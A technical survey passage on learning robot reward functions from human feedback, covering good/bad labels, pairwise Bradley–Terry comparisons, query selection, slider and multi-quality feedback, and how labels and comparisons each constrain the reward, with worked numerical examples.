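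PREC begins with the recorded movements of all users and ignores their labels. It trains a network to predict how the robot's state will change after each action, then freezes the part of the network that turns states and actions into useful features. On top of this shared part, it places one small reward model per group, and alternates between two steps:

1. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model makes that user's labels most probable.
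2. It refits each group's reward model, giving full weight to the labels of its own members and a weight of 0.05 to everyone else's.

Because the probabilities of a user's labels multiply, a modest number of labels can determine her group. If one reward model gives each of her 50 labels a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.7, the whole set is about 800 times as probable under the first. The small weight given to users outside a group keeps that group's reward model from overfitting when the group has few members. After eight rounds, PREC trains a policy for each group on the recorded behaviour.

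All the labels in the experiments came from scripted users rather than real people. Kim and colleagues wrote 30 of these users for each of four simulated walking and running robots. Each script scores a segment from 0 to 1 on three features, such as posture, direction and speed, and labels it "good" if the weighted average exceeds 0.5. For example, a segment that scores 0.5 for posture, 0.9 for direction and 0.2 for speed averages 0.59 for a user with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it is labelled good. If the posture and speed weights are swapped, it averages 0.44 and is labelled bad.

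With 50 labels per user, PREC recovered groups of users with similar weights. Kim and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. For five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27, even though the alternative, unlike PREC, had access to the three features behind the labels. For two groups, the scores were closer, at 0.64 for PREC and 0.62 for the best alternative.

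The policies for three or five groups also satisfied the scripted users better than a single shared policy or 30 individual ones, both on average and among the worst-off 30%. This largely held when the researchers added errors that changed 16% or 28% of the labels. Grouping helps mainly when labels are scarce. In another test on one robot with 500 labels from each user, individual reward models gave the highest average satisfaction.

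The scripted users all have the same threshold of 0.5 and differ only in their weights. Real users with identical tastes may be strict or lenient, which matters a great deal for labels. PREC has no separate term for strictness, so it would have to treat a strict and a lenient user as wanting different things, and might put them in different groups. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

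### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White and colleagues' method lets the threshold move. It also allows more than two answers, from "very bad" to "very good" for instance, with "bad" and "good" as the simplest case. The reward model first predicts a discounted return R̂ for every rated clip, and a normalisation places these returns between 0 and 1:

R̃ = (R̂ − lowest R̂ in the dataset) / (highest R̂ − lowest R̂)

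The method then divides this range into one band per class, with boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, …, Bₙ = 1. It sets the boundaries by sorting the clips by predicted return and counting how many the person put in each class. If she called three of five clips bad, the upper boundary of the "bad" band goes halfway between the predicted returns of the third and fourth clips.

The probability that she puts a clip in class i is

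Q(i) = exp[−k(R̃ − Bᵢ)(R̃ − Bᵢ₊₁)] / Σⱼ exp[−k(R̃ − Bⱼ)(R̃ − Bⱼ₊₁)]

Inside a band, the product of the two brackets is negative, which makes the exponent positive and the class likely. Outside the band, the exponent is negative. The constant k sets how quickly the probabilities change from one class to the next. The loss is the sum of −log Q over the classes the person chose, so it is large when the model gave her answers low probabilities.

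In an example with five clips, the predicted returns are 2, 4, 5, 9 and 12, and the person called the last two good. The normalised returns are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and the boundary falls at 0.5. With k = 10, the clip at 0.7 has an exponent of −10 × 0.7 × 0.2 = −1.4 for "bad" and −10 × 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.6 for "good". The probability of "good" is e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^−1.4), or 88%, so a "good" label gives a loss of 0.13.

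Suppose she had called the clip at 0.2 good and the one at 0.7 bad. The count would still be three bad and two good, so the boundary wouldn't move. But the model gives the clip at 0.2 only a 5% chance of being good, so her label for it would add 3.0 to the loss. To reduce the loss, the fitting procedure would have to raise that clip's predicted return and lower the other's.

With two classes, the formula simplifies to P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(R̃ − B₁))). This is the same logistic curve as PREC's, except that the boundary depends on the dataset instead of being fixed at zero. The advantage of matching the share of clips in each class is that the boundary adapts to strict and lenient people, who label very different proportions of clips "good".

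Normalising the returns also gives up part of what made labels attractive. "Good" now means being in the top two-fifths of these five clips. It doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of reward, because adding 100 to every predicted return changes neither the normalised returns nor the loss. A strict person watching good clips and a lenient one watching poor clips could both label two in five good, and the model would put the boundary in the same place. The labels still show how many clips lie above the person's threshold, which comparisons among the same clips would not.

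Because of the normalisation, a new clip can also change an earlier clip's chance of being good. If a sixth clip has a predicted return of 22 and the person calls it good, the normalised return of the clip with a return of 9 falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and the boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The earlier clip's chance of being good then falls from 88% to 73%, although its return and label have not changed.

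Two classes may not be the best number. When one of the researchers rated a simulated running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, though each number was tested in only three runs. With scripted ratings, more classes helped one walking robot and hurt another. But White and colleagues' user study used two classes, and ratings did about as well as comparisons or better.

### When nearly every label is the same

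As the robot improves, more of its clips are labelled "good", and when it gets stuck, nearly all of them may be labelled "bad". If 98% of clips are good, the average label carries only about a seventh of a bit of information. When a logistic model already gives a clip a 98% chance of being good, a "good" label also has little effect on training, because the gradient with respect to the clip's predicted score is only one twenty-fifth as large as it would be at 50%.

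White and colleagues name this class imbalance as a limitation of ratings, and expect it to get worse over long training runs in which the robot keeps supplying clips from its latest policy. Their method is also awkward when the person calls every clip good. The boundary then drops to 0, and the normalisation always puts some clip at 0 as well, so the model gives that clip a 50% chance of being good whatever rewards it assigns. It can reduce the loss only by pushing the other clips towards the top of the range. The person's labels don't support this gap, because even if she clearly prefers some of the good clips, the labels don't record which ones.

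PREC's experiments largely avoid the problem because the recorded behaviour comes from random, middling and expert policies in a ratio of 1:2:2. A robot that learns from its own recent attempts lacks this mixture. A system can find informative clips by training several reward models and requesting feedback on the clips where they disagree most, as White and colleagues did with their scripted ratings. This helps as long as the robot still produces some borderline behaviour.

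The person can also restore the balance by becoming stricter. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers do this unprompted as the learner improves, but they had not tested the idea. Stricter labels separate the good from the very good but, as with the stricter laundry rule, they contradict the earlier ones. (Even within a few minutes, Yu and colleagues' raters gave the same clip the same binary label only 76% of the time.) TAMER can follow a rising standard if its model gives more weight to recent signals, as Knox and Stone recommend. PREC and rating-based reinforcement learning fit all the labels together, as if each person had kept to one threshold.

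## Preferences between pairs of behaviours

A person who becomes stricter as the robot improves may label a clip bad that she would have labelled good a week earlier. Her answer can stay the same if she compares two clips, because she doesn't need a threshold for what counts as good. For the same reason, a strict person and a lenient one who want the same things should choose the same clip. Comparisons also stay informative once the robot can do the job, since people can still prefer one good attempt to another.

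*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) argues that people cannot reliably assign a value to a single robot trajectory, because it isn't obvious what number a given behaviour deserves. Demonstrations avoid numbers, but the way people steer a robot may differ from the way they would like it to move. Choosing between two trajectories avoids both problems. The argument is stronger against scores than against yes-or-no labels, which don't require a number, although the labeller still has to decide how good a trajectory must be to get a yes.

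### The Bradley–Terry model

If people always chose the segment with the higher return, every answer would give an inequality between two returns. But people make mistakes, and they may choose either segment when the two are nearly equal. If every answer were still treated as an inequality, a single contradictory answer could leave no reward function that satisfies them all.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the inequality into a probability. It gives each item a positive strength and assumes that the chance of choosing an item is its share of the two strengths. If segment A has a strength of 3 and segment B a strength of 1, a person chooses A three times in four. A return R can be negative, so reward learning uses e^R as the strength, which is always positive:

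P(A preferred) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by e^(R_A) gives the second. This is the logistic curve that PREC uses for good/bad labels, with the difference between two returns in place of the distance from a threshold.

Suppose the reward model gives a clean insertion a return of 3 and a scraping one a return of 2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the clean insertion 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would raise this to 95%, and equal returns would give 50%.

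If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. This product is the likelihood, and fitting looks for the rewards that make it as large as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which the fitting procedure minimises:

loss = −Σ [y log P(A preferred) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred)]

Here y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if she chose B. In the example, choosing the clean insertion adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing the scraping one adds 1.31. This is the cross-entropy loss of a success classifier, applied to pairs instead of single images.

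In this model, larger rewards represent more predictable choices. Doubling every reward, for example, would raise the 73% to 88%. If people preferred the clean insertion in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted difference in reward would be about 1. If they preferred it in all 100, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, so only some other limit on the model would stop the difference from growing.

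### From a segment to its steps

People compare whole segments, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step. The reward model therefore predicts a reward for each step, as in PREC, but adds these rewards up instead of averaging them. When a person chooses A, the loss pushes up the predicted reward of every step in A and pushes down that of every step in B, each with a strength of 1 − P(A preferred), which is 0.27 in the example above.

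A preference between two well-matched segments is more precise than a label on a whole segment. Suppose both segments begin with the same smooth approach, but only one goes on to scrape the board. When the person chooses the clean one, the loss raises the reward for the approach in one segment and lowers it by the same amount in the other. These changes cancel, so the loss mainly lowers the reward for scraping. A "bad" label on the scraping segment alone would have lowered the reward for the approach as well.

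If one segment shows an approach and the other shows the gripper letting go, comparing them cancels nothing out. Torne and colleagues object that two segments may come from different stages of a task, which also makes them hard for a person to compare. Biyik and colleagues keep the trajectories in a pair comparable by starting both from the same state, which is easy in a simulator but takes careful resetting on a real robot.

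Adding up the rewards from each step assumes that people value a good moment at the start of a clip as much as one at the end, and that they judge a clip by its total reward. Work on the regret model and contrastive preference learning disputes the second assumption.

### A backflip in 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this loss to train neural-network reward models for eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. People compared clips of one to two seconds. In some earlier systems, they had compared whole trajectories, which took about ten times as long per answer. The reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. Clips shorter than these saved people little time, and single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result.

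The person can choose either clip, call them equally good, or say she can't compare them. A tie counts as y = ½, so the loss is lowest when the model gives both clips the same return. The system discards pairs she can't compare.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the model to allow for careless answers. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, a mistake is almost impossible when the returns are far apart. If one clip's predicted return is 10 higher than the other's and the person presses the wrong key, her answer adds 10 to the loss and can distort the rewards. They assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which changes the probability of an answer from P to 0.9P + 0.05 and reduces the loss from the same mistake to 3.

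To decide which pairs of clips to show a person, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models, each on a different random resample of the person's answers. The average of the models' normalised outputs serves as the reward. The system draws many pairs of clips from the robot's latest behaviour, uses each model to predict which clip the person will prefer, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. The researchers call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

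Robots trained with 700 human answers per task did nearly as well as robots trained on the benchmark's own reward. Contractors gave most of the answers. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 answers took 35 minutes to an hour. The researchers ran each task only once with human answers, and one of them supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks.

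They also tested a scripted teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task. They worked better than scripted answers for Ant, a simulated walking robot, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The Atari games were harder, and training with 5,500 human answers per game gave uneven results. In Qbert, the trained agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

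Unlike those tasks, the backflip had no reward that someone had already written. One or more of the researchers watched clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and answered 900 queries in less than an hour. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat the move. Success labels would have been a poor way to start because an untrained Hopper is unlikely to complete a flip by chance, whereas in almost any pair of clips one comes a little closer to a flip than the other.

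### Collecting every comparison before training

In one variation, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a video game based on table tennis, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys.

The player probably learned to prolong volleys without winning points because the comparisons only used clips from early in training. A beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball, so those comparisons established that missing is bad but included few examples of winning a point. Once the player could return every shot, it was in situations that no comparison covered, and the reward model gave it no reason to end the volley. If the queries had continued, they would have compared endless volleys with points won, and the answers would have favoured winning. Human error wasn't the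 cause, because a scripted teacher supplied the comparisons in this test.

The same thing can happen with a fixed success classifier. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. This matters most when the early behaviour is poor, as it was here. Recordings that already include skilled play would cover more of the game.

### PEBBLE: exploring first and reusing old experience

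Asking throughout training makes learning harder because the reward changes whenever new answers arrive. Christiano and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour. These cope with a changing reward but need a great deal of practice. Algorithms that store and reuse old experience need less, but each stored step keeps the reward it had when the robot took it. If the person has since shown that she dislikes scraping, thousands of stored scrapes may still have high rewards.

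*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solves this by recalculating the reward of every stored step each time it updates the reward model. This relabelling takes computer time but no human time, because the reward model can score old behaviour as easily as new.

PEBBLE's second addition is a period of unsupervised exploration before the first query. An untrained robot twitches, and a person comparing two clips of twitching has little basis for preferring either. During exploration, the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This reward is log ‖s − s_k‖, where s is the current state and s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited. The robot gets −2.3 if that neighbour is at a distance of 0.1, and 0 if it is at a distance of 1. After 10,000 steps, the robot has produced more varied behaviour for the person to compare.

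Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks and six simulated manipulation tasks, with ten runs each and a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward in all three locomotion tasks. Their version of Christiano and colleagues' method did worse than its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling alone greatly improved learning, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the older method on two of the three locomotion tasks, so its benefit isn't specific to PEBBLE.

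The researchers then answered queries themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught a Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Nobody compared the quality of the two backflips, and the robots came from different benchmarks, so the 18-to-1 ratio only roughly indicates the improvement. The researchers also used 200 comparisons to teach a simulated two-legged walker to walk on both legs. Under the benchmark's handwritten reward, it had earned the maximum score by walking on only one.

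### Which pair to show

Much of the work on choosing queries for robots uses a simpler reward model than a neural network. An engineer chooses a few features to describe each trajectory, such as speed or distance from obstacles. The return is modelled as a weighted sum of these features, and the robot has to learn the weights. Suppose trajectory A scores 0.9 for gentleness and 0.3 for speed, while B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A is 0.5 higher in gentleness and 0.5 lower in speed, so a person who prefers it probably gives gentleness the larger weight. The system keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it after each answer, using the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for mistakes.

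One popular rule, called volume removal, picks the pair whose answer should rule out the most sets of weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that this rule can pick questions people can't answer reliably. For example, a household robot needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. Under this rule, the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

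Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories, even though the robot would learn nothing from the person's choice between them. This happens because the rule favours pairs for which the robot cannot predict the person's choice. In practice the rule works because the search for the best pair usually stops at another pair before it reaches two identical trajectories.

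Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead, which separates the two reasons why an answer may be hard to predict:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the weights)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew her weights, because she finds the choice difficult.

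Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to care more about gentleness or about speed, and these two possibilities predict opposite choices. Its uncertainty about her answer is then 1 bit. If the clips are so similar that she would choose the one she likes better only 73% of the time, the second term is 0.84 and the question provides 0.16 bits of information. If she would choose it 99% of the time, the question provides 0.92 bits. A question about two identical clips provides no information. In the plate example, if she prefers whichever speed is closer to her ideal, the robot could ask her to compare 2 and 8 metres per second. This also tests whether her ideal is above or below 5, and she can see the difference.

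In simulations, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, and people who used it with a single-armed Fetch robot found its questions easier. Bıyık and colleagues also propose that the robot stop asking when even the best remaining question isn't worth the time or other burden of answering it.

PEBBLE's default way of choosing queries has a weakness similar to that of volume removal. It picks pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50%, and these include pairs of equally good behaviours. This method and ensemble disagreement both beat random choice on the four-legged robot, though neither helped on the two simpler locomotion tasks. But the teacher in those tests was a script that could tell apart any two clips with different returns, however close. A person might have been unable to answer many of the same queries.

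Finding the best pair also takes computing time, and participants in an earlier study complained about the wait. Biyik and colleagues (2024) choose a whole batch of pairs at once, so that people can answer without pauses and several people can share the work. Within a batch, the system can't use one answer to improve the next question, and the most informative pairs are often nearly identical, so the method selects for variety as well as information.

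A question can also be informative and easy to answer but make no difference to what the robot does. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) argues that finding the exact weights wastes questions, because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Information gain gives a weight that matters only for a few unusual trajectories as much importance as any other. The paper's method lets the designer define when two reward functions count as similar, for instance when they rank trajectories in the same order. It then chooses the question that is expected to bring the remaining candidate reward functions closest to agreement. This improved on information gain by up to 85% when the robot used the learned reward in a new setting.

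### How much better?

A choice doesn't show whether the person found one clip slightly better or far better. The Bradley–Terry model can infer strength of preference only from how often people make the same choice across similar pairs. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice with a slider that runs from −1 to 1. The paper assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the difference between the clips' returns, until the difference is large enough that the person pushes the slider all the way to one end. If a difference of 4 is enough for that, a difference of 1 puts the slider at 0.25. A position between the ends therefore gives an estimate of the difference.

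In a driving simulation, weights learned from 20 slider answers were closer to the true weights than those learned from 20 choices, which included an "about equal" option. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, the slider weights scored 0.86 and the choice weights 0.77. Wilde and colleagues then asked two groups, of 18 and 14 people, about videos of a Fetch robot serving a drink. The slider again led to better predictions of people's later answers, but people did not clearly prefer the resulting robot behaviour. They also found choosing easier and did not find the slider more expressive.

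People were also imprecise with the slider. Based on pilot trials, the researchers assumed a typical error of 0.35, more than a sixth of the slider's full length. The slider provides more information than a simple comparison, but it brings back some of the difficulty that comparisons are meant to avoid, because the person has to put a number on how much better one clip is.

### Separate comparisons for separate qualities

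Torne and colleagues think the main problem is the question "which is better overall?" One of their tasks is to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Different people, or one person on different days, may give contradictory answers without anyone making a mistake.

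In Freeform Preference Learning, published in June 2026, annotators watch two complete attempts side by side and say which is better on each of several named qualities, such as speed or hygiene. The reward model is a vision-language model that takes camera images and the name of a quality, and outputs a score for that quality. It learns by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss summed over the qualities. Because the names are ordinary words, the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same.

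The method trains the policy to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores written into the instruction rather than merged into one reward. At test time, the instruction specifies high scores. This is similar to how RECAP marks actions as positive or negative, but with a separate number for each quality.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real Franka arm, with 20 trials per method on each of four tasks. "Imitation with successes" means copying the original demonstrations plus the robot's own successful attempts. The two single-preference versions use only a judgement of which attempt is better overall. One uses the same number of video pairs as the freeform method, and the other uses more pairs to bring the number of answers closer to the freeform total. The table gives success rates in percent.

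| | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube into named bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Imitation with successes | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| Single preference, same pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| Single preference, more pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Freeform preferences | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

The cube task favours the freeform method because one overall score doesn't specify which of three bowls the robot should use. On this task, the other methods did about as well as guessing. Without it, the freeform method still averages 73%, and the next best averages 40%. The number of answers doesn't explain this gap. For the toast, the second single-preference version used 1,492 comparisons and succeeded in 10% of trials, while the freeform method used about as many answers, from only 295 pairs of videos.

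Comparisons do not always beat success labels. On the real tasks, single preferences, which record only which attempt was better overall, did no better on average than copying the successful attempts. In a simulated task where the robot had to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order, complete successes were rare in the data. Single preferences reached 73% to 79% on that task, against 17% for a method like RECAP that learned from success and failure, and the freeform method reached 84%.

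A second simulated task suggests that keeping the qualities separate helps a policy combine them in new ways. The recordings showed a robot putting a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. Given a request for the right peg and high speed, the freeform policy took about 253 steps, while policies trained on single preferences took more than 390.

Annotators named their own qualities only for the toast task, where they used 41 labels covering six topics. For the other three real tasks, the researchers set the list in advance. The results are therefore better evidence for asking about qualities separately than for letting people word them freely. Each answer about a quality also took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because annotators could give several answers after watching the videos once.

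Whoever sets the target scores at test time, instead of the annotator, now has to decide how to trade speed against care. Torne and colleagues list the choice of these scores as an unsolved problem.

### Acrobatic flight

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) used pairwise comparisons to train a small four-rotor drone to fly continuous vertical loops, a task that is mostly about style. One person compared 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second simulated clips, giving 1,000 usable answers and answering "I can't tell" for the other 64. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The policy then flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. With the same settings, the researchers also taught the drone to fly a vertical figure of eight, for which they had written no reward.

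Their method replaces the logistic formula with one that takes the reward model's own uncertainty into account. An ensemble of five models scores each step, and the spread of the scores measures how uncertain the reward is. The probability of preferring A is

P(A preferred) = Φ((R_A − R_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where R_A and R_B are the average predicted returns, σ_A and σ_B are their uncertainties, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the returns differ by 1 and the combined uncertainty is also 1, the probability is 84%. If the uncertainty is 2, it falls to 69%. The drone also earns a bonus for visiting states where the models disagree, which is where new comparisons should help most.

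With comparisons from a scripted teacher, this method reached 88.4% of the score the drone achieved by training directly on a handwritten reward. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method reached 55.2%. Each figure is an average of three training runs that differed widely, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The scores also measure agreement with the handwritten reward, not how good the loops looked to a person.

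That distinction matters because the human annotator's preferences often differed from the handwritten reward's rankings. Excluding ties, the annotator preferred the clip with the higher reward in 60.7% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The annotator had written the reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the gap. Merk and colleagues conclude that a formula misses much of what people value in a manoeuvre, such as smoothness and timing.

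This is plausible, but the figure probably exaggerates the problem. The system selected many of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, and such pairs are likely to be close calls. The study also didn't measure how often the annotator would make the same choice again, so some of the disagreement may be due to inconsistency. The camera view also limits what an observer can judge. It shows the shape of a loop, but not how much energy the drone used or how hard the controller had to work. Even the shape may look different from another angle.

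## What each answer determines about the reward, and what using both adds

Suppose a robot arm has recorded four clips of equal length, A, B, C and D. Under the reward of the person watching them, their returns are 1, 2, 6 and 7, though she can't state these numbers herself. She calls a clip good when its return is above 4. The robot has no access to any of these numbers and has to learn from her answers.

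If she labels all four clips correctly, she marks A and B bad and C and D good. Every good clip must be better than every bad one, so her labels order four of the six possible pairs. They don't show whether B is better than A or D is better than C, so a robot that learned only from these labels might choose C even if D is better.

Three comparisons can put all four clips in order. She prefers B to A, C to B and D to C, and these answers imply her preferences for the other three pairs. Someone who doesn't already know which clips are next to each other in the ranking may need up to five comparisons. But the ranking doesn't show whether any clip is acceptable. People with thresholds of 0 and 10 would give the same three answers, although the first would accept all four clips and the second would reject them all.

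The logistic models for labels and comparisons allow for mistakes:

P(C labelled good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(6 − 4))) = 88%

P(D preferred to C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(7 − 6))) = 73%

P(C preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(6 − 2))) = 98%

Suppose a reward model gets every return too high by 10. Its predictions for the comparisons are still 73% and 98%, because the differences between returns haven't changed. But it now gives clip B a return of 12, so with the threshold still at 4, it predicts only a 0.03% chance that B is labelled bad. Her "bad" label is therefore strong evidence against this model, but her comparisons are no evidence against it.

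### The same count with 100 clips

A set of 100 clips contains 4,950 pairs. If the person labels half of the clips good, her labels order 50 × 50 = 2,500 of those pairs. If she labels 90 clips good and 10 bad, they order 900 pairs, and if she labels every clip good, they order none.

The 100 clips have 100! possible orders, and in the worst case an error-free comparison rules out no more than half of those that remain. Guaranteeing a full ranking therefore takes at least log₂(100!), or about 525, comparisons. If the labels split the clips evenly, only the order within each half is unknown, and finding it takes at least 429 comparisons. The 100 labels save about 96 comparisons, so with an even split, a label contributes about as much to finding the order as a comparison does.

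Someone who already has the full ranking can find the threshold with at most seven labels, by labeling the middle clip, then the middle of the half that contains the threshold, and so on. Starting with labels makes it possible to skip ranking the bad clips, since a robot rarely needs to know which of its bad attempts was the worst. Ranking only the 50 good clips takes at least 215 comparisons, for a total of at least 315 answers with the 100 labels.

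A reward model doesn't need a full ranking, since it generalises from each clip to similar ones. People also make mistakes, which increase the number of answers needed. The counts are useful mainly for showing what each kind of answer leaves unknown.

### The missing zero point

If every return rose by 10, a robot choosing among the four clips would still choose D. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, sets the reward of one arbitrary point to zero, which loses nothing because adding a constant doesn't affect comparisons. But his rewards apply to whole trajectories. When a model learns a reward for each step, a constant added to every step raises the return of a longer episode more, so it can change which episode the robot chooses.

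Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises the total for any 50-step clip by 5, so comparing two such clips can't reveal the change. Suppose the arm can insert its peg in 10 steps, which earns 5 and ends the episode, or hold still for 100 steps until time runs out, which earns 0. With the extra 0.1 per step, inserting the peg earns 6 and waiting earns 10, so the best policy becomes waiting. The same happens with any constant above about 0.056.

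A constant that is too low can be worse. Suppose a careful insertion takes 60 steps and earns a total reward of 5, while a collision ends the episode after 5 steps and earns −2. Subtracting 0.2 from every step leaves the insertion with −7 and the collision with −3, so the robot gets more reward by crashing.

One remedy is to give every episode the same length. If the arm stays at the finish for the remaining 90 steps and collects the extra 0.1 there too, insertion earns 15 and waiting earns 10, so insertion is again the better policy. Another is to ask people to compare attempts of different lengths. A person who prefers the 10-step insertion to 100 steps of waiting gives evidence against any constant above 0.056. Comparisons can therefore provide information about the zero point, but not when the clips have equal length. Short clips of equal length are common, though, because people can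 judge them quickly.

### When a label supplies the right zero

Labels put each clip above or below a threshold, but they determine the constant only in some models. They do in PREC, which fixes the threshold at an average reward of 0, so adding 0.1 to every step changes the predicted chance of a "good" label. In White and colleagues' rating-based method, normalising the returns removes the constant, so labels can't determine it. Nor can they in any model that can move the threshold and the rewards together.

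Even if the person's threshold for "good" stays fixed, it may be the wrong place to set zero reward for the task. Suppose she calls waiting clips good 60% of the time and insertion clips good 95% of the time. PREC's formula gives waiting an average reward of about 0.4 per step, or 40 over 100 steps. It gives insertion about 2.9 per step, but only 29 over 10 steps. The robot therefore waits, even though she labels insertion clips good more often.

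A strict person can cause the opposite problem. If she calls clips of a slow, careful insertion good only 40% of the time, 60 steps earn about −24. If she calls collisions good 5% of the time, a 5-step collision earns about −15, and the robot crashes. (All these examples leave out discounting.)

If an episode can end early, a reward of zero should mean that continuing for another step is worth as much as stopping. Someone who answers "Was this good?" isn't comparing those two options. A success reward has a sensible zero, since waiting earns nothing, but only because the designer chose to give 0 for everything short of success. RECAP's −1 per step is also the designer's choice. Labels can supply a zero point, but someone still has to check that it suits the task.

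### Turning labels into comparisons

A pair with one good clip and one bad clip can serve as a comparison, as in the SOAR experiment. For logistic labels, this conversion is mathematically exact. Suppose the person labels B and C independently, using the same threshold. The chance that she calls C good and B bad is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 78%. The chance of the reverse is 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.4%. When the two labels differ, C is therefore the good one 98% of the time, which is also the Bradley–Terry probability that she prefers C to B. In general,

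P(C good, B bad) / P(B good, C bad) = e^(R_C − R_B)

The threshold has dropped out of the formula. This makes the conversion convenient, but the comparisons no longer contain information about the threshold, which only the labels provided. The threshold drops out only if it is the same for both labels. If it differs, a clip that a strict person calls bad may be better than one that a lenient person calls good.

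Binary labels also don't rank two clips that get the same label. Under the same model, C and D get different labels only 16% of the time, so the person would have to label both clips about six times, on average, to get labels that differ, while a direct comparison gives an answer the first time.

The implied comparisons also look like more evidence than they are. Only 100 judgements, split evenly between good and bad, imply 2,500 comparisons. If the person mistakenly labels the worst clip good, leaving 49 labelled bad, it is wrongly ranked above all 49. A fitting procedure that treats the comparisons as independent answers will produce an overconfident estimate of the reward.

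*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vision-language model, not a person, labeled the attempts in SOAR as successes or failures. Some labels were wrong, and some attempts involved tasks that were impossible in the scene or already under way. The team discarded 45% of the attempts before building comparisons from the rest.

### Turning comparisons into labels

Converting pairwise preferences into binary labels requires a threshold that the comparisons don't provide. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives every step of the preferred clip a reward of +1 and every step of the rejected clip −1. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from stored behaviour, can then use these rewards without a separate reward model.

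Xu and colleagues prove that these labels explain the answers as well as possible if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair appears twice in the data. A larger gap between the two returns always fits the person's choice better. Since the clips have no steps in common, every reward can go to its limit. But the rewards that best explain the answers may be far from the person's own.

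If she compares A with B and C with D, then B and D get +1 and A and C get −1. B has a higher reward than C, although its true return is 2 and C's is 6. If she instead compares A with B, B with C and C with D, her answers rank all four clips, but B and C each win once and lose once. Repeated labels act as an average, so the clips get −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the large gap between B and C disappears. With all six comparisons, the averages are −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1, which restores the order. The converted label therefore measures how often a clip wins, which depends on the clips it is compared with, while a person's good/bad label is meant to depend on the clip alone.

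Xu and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets of stored behaviour from three simulated walking and running robots, with scripted preferences between 20-step clips. Policies trained with binary labels scored 65 on average, against 56 for policies trained with a reward model fitted to the comparisons and 85 for policies trained on the true reward. They beat the reward-model policies on seven of the nine datasets. They came close to or exceeded the true-reward policies on the three datasets that mixed expert with middling behaviour, probably because many random pairs there contain one clearly better clip.

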